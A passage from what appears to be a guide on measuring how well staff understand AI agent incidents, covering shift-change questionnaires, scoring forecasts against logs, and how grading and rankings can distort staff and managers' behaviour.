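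Organisations can also measure awareness in real incidents. *The Incident Management Measurement Tool (IMMT)* describes a tool designed to assess how health departments manage emergencies, in both real incidents and realistic exercises. For AI incidents, the lead could ask each responder at every shift change to write briefly whether the agent is still acting, what most likely caused the problem and what will happen in the next hour. Someone could later mark the factual answers and forecasts against the logs, even if nobody established the cause.

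This would take a minute or two per person and would probably improve the handover anyway. Minor incidents are the best place to start because they are more common and staff have more time. After a few dozen incidents, the organisation could check whether people who did well in exercises also understood real incidents better.

### When staff know they are being graded

People behave differently when a score affects their career. A player who expects questions about numbers may memorise that the agent changed 40 records and pay less attention to why. If managers rank individuals, an engineer who spots something in the log has a reason to keep quiet about it until after the next freeze, because this would raise the engineer's rank, even though it would harm the response.

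Ranking players also makes their probability scores less trustworthy. Players get the best Brier score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe, but a player may have a better chance of coming first out of 12 by claiming to be certain of one explanation.

Managers face similar temptations. A head of department whose budget depends on the result may choose an easy scenario or drop hints to staff the day before. Someone outside the department should therefore write the scenario and keep the scoring key.

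If the scores have no consequences, players may see no point in the questions and leave them blank or guess. A reasonable compromise is to explain why the organisation is collecting the answers, give each player their own results in private, and give managers only the results for the group. In a team with one lawyer, a result for "legal" would identify that person, so results for roles held by very few people also need to be kept from managers.

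Some employers will still want to use scores to decide who may lead an AI incident response. They would need results from many scenarios with different causes, and evidence that the scores predict how well people lead. Candidates should know the standard in advance and be able to challenge how their answers were marked, because an engineer who disagrees with the scoring key may have noticed something its writers missed.
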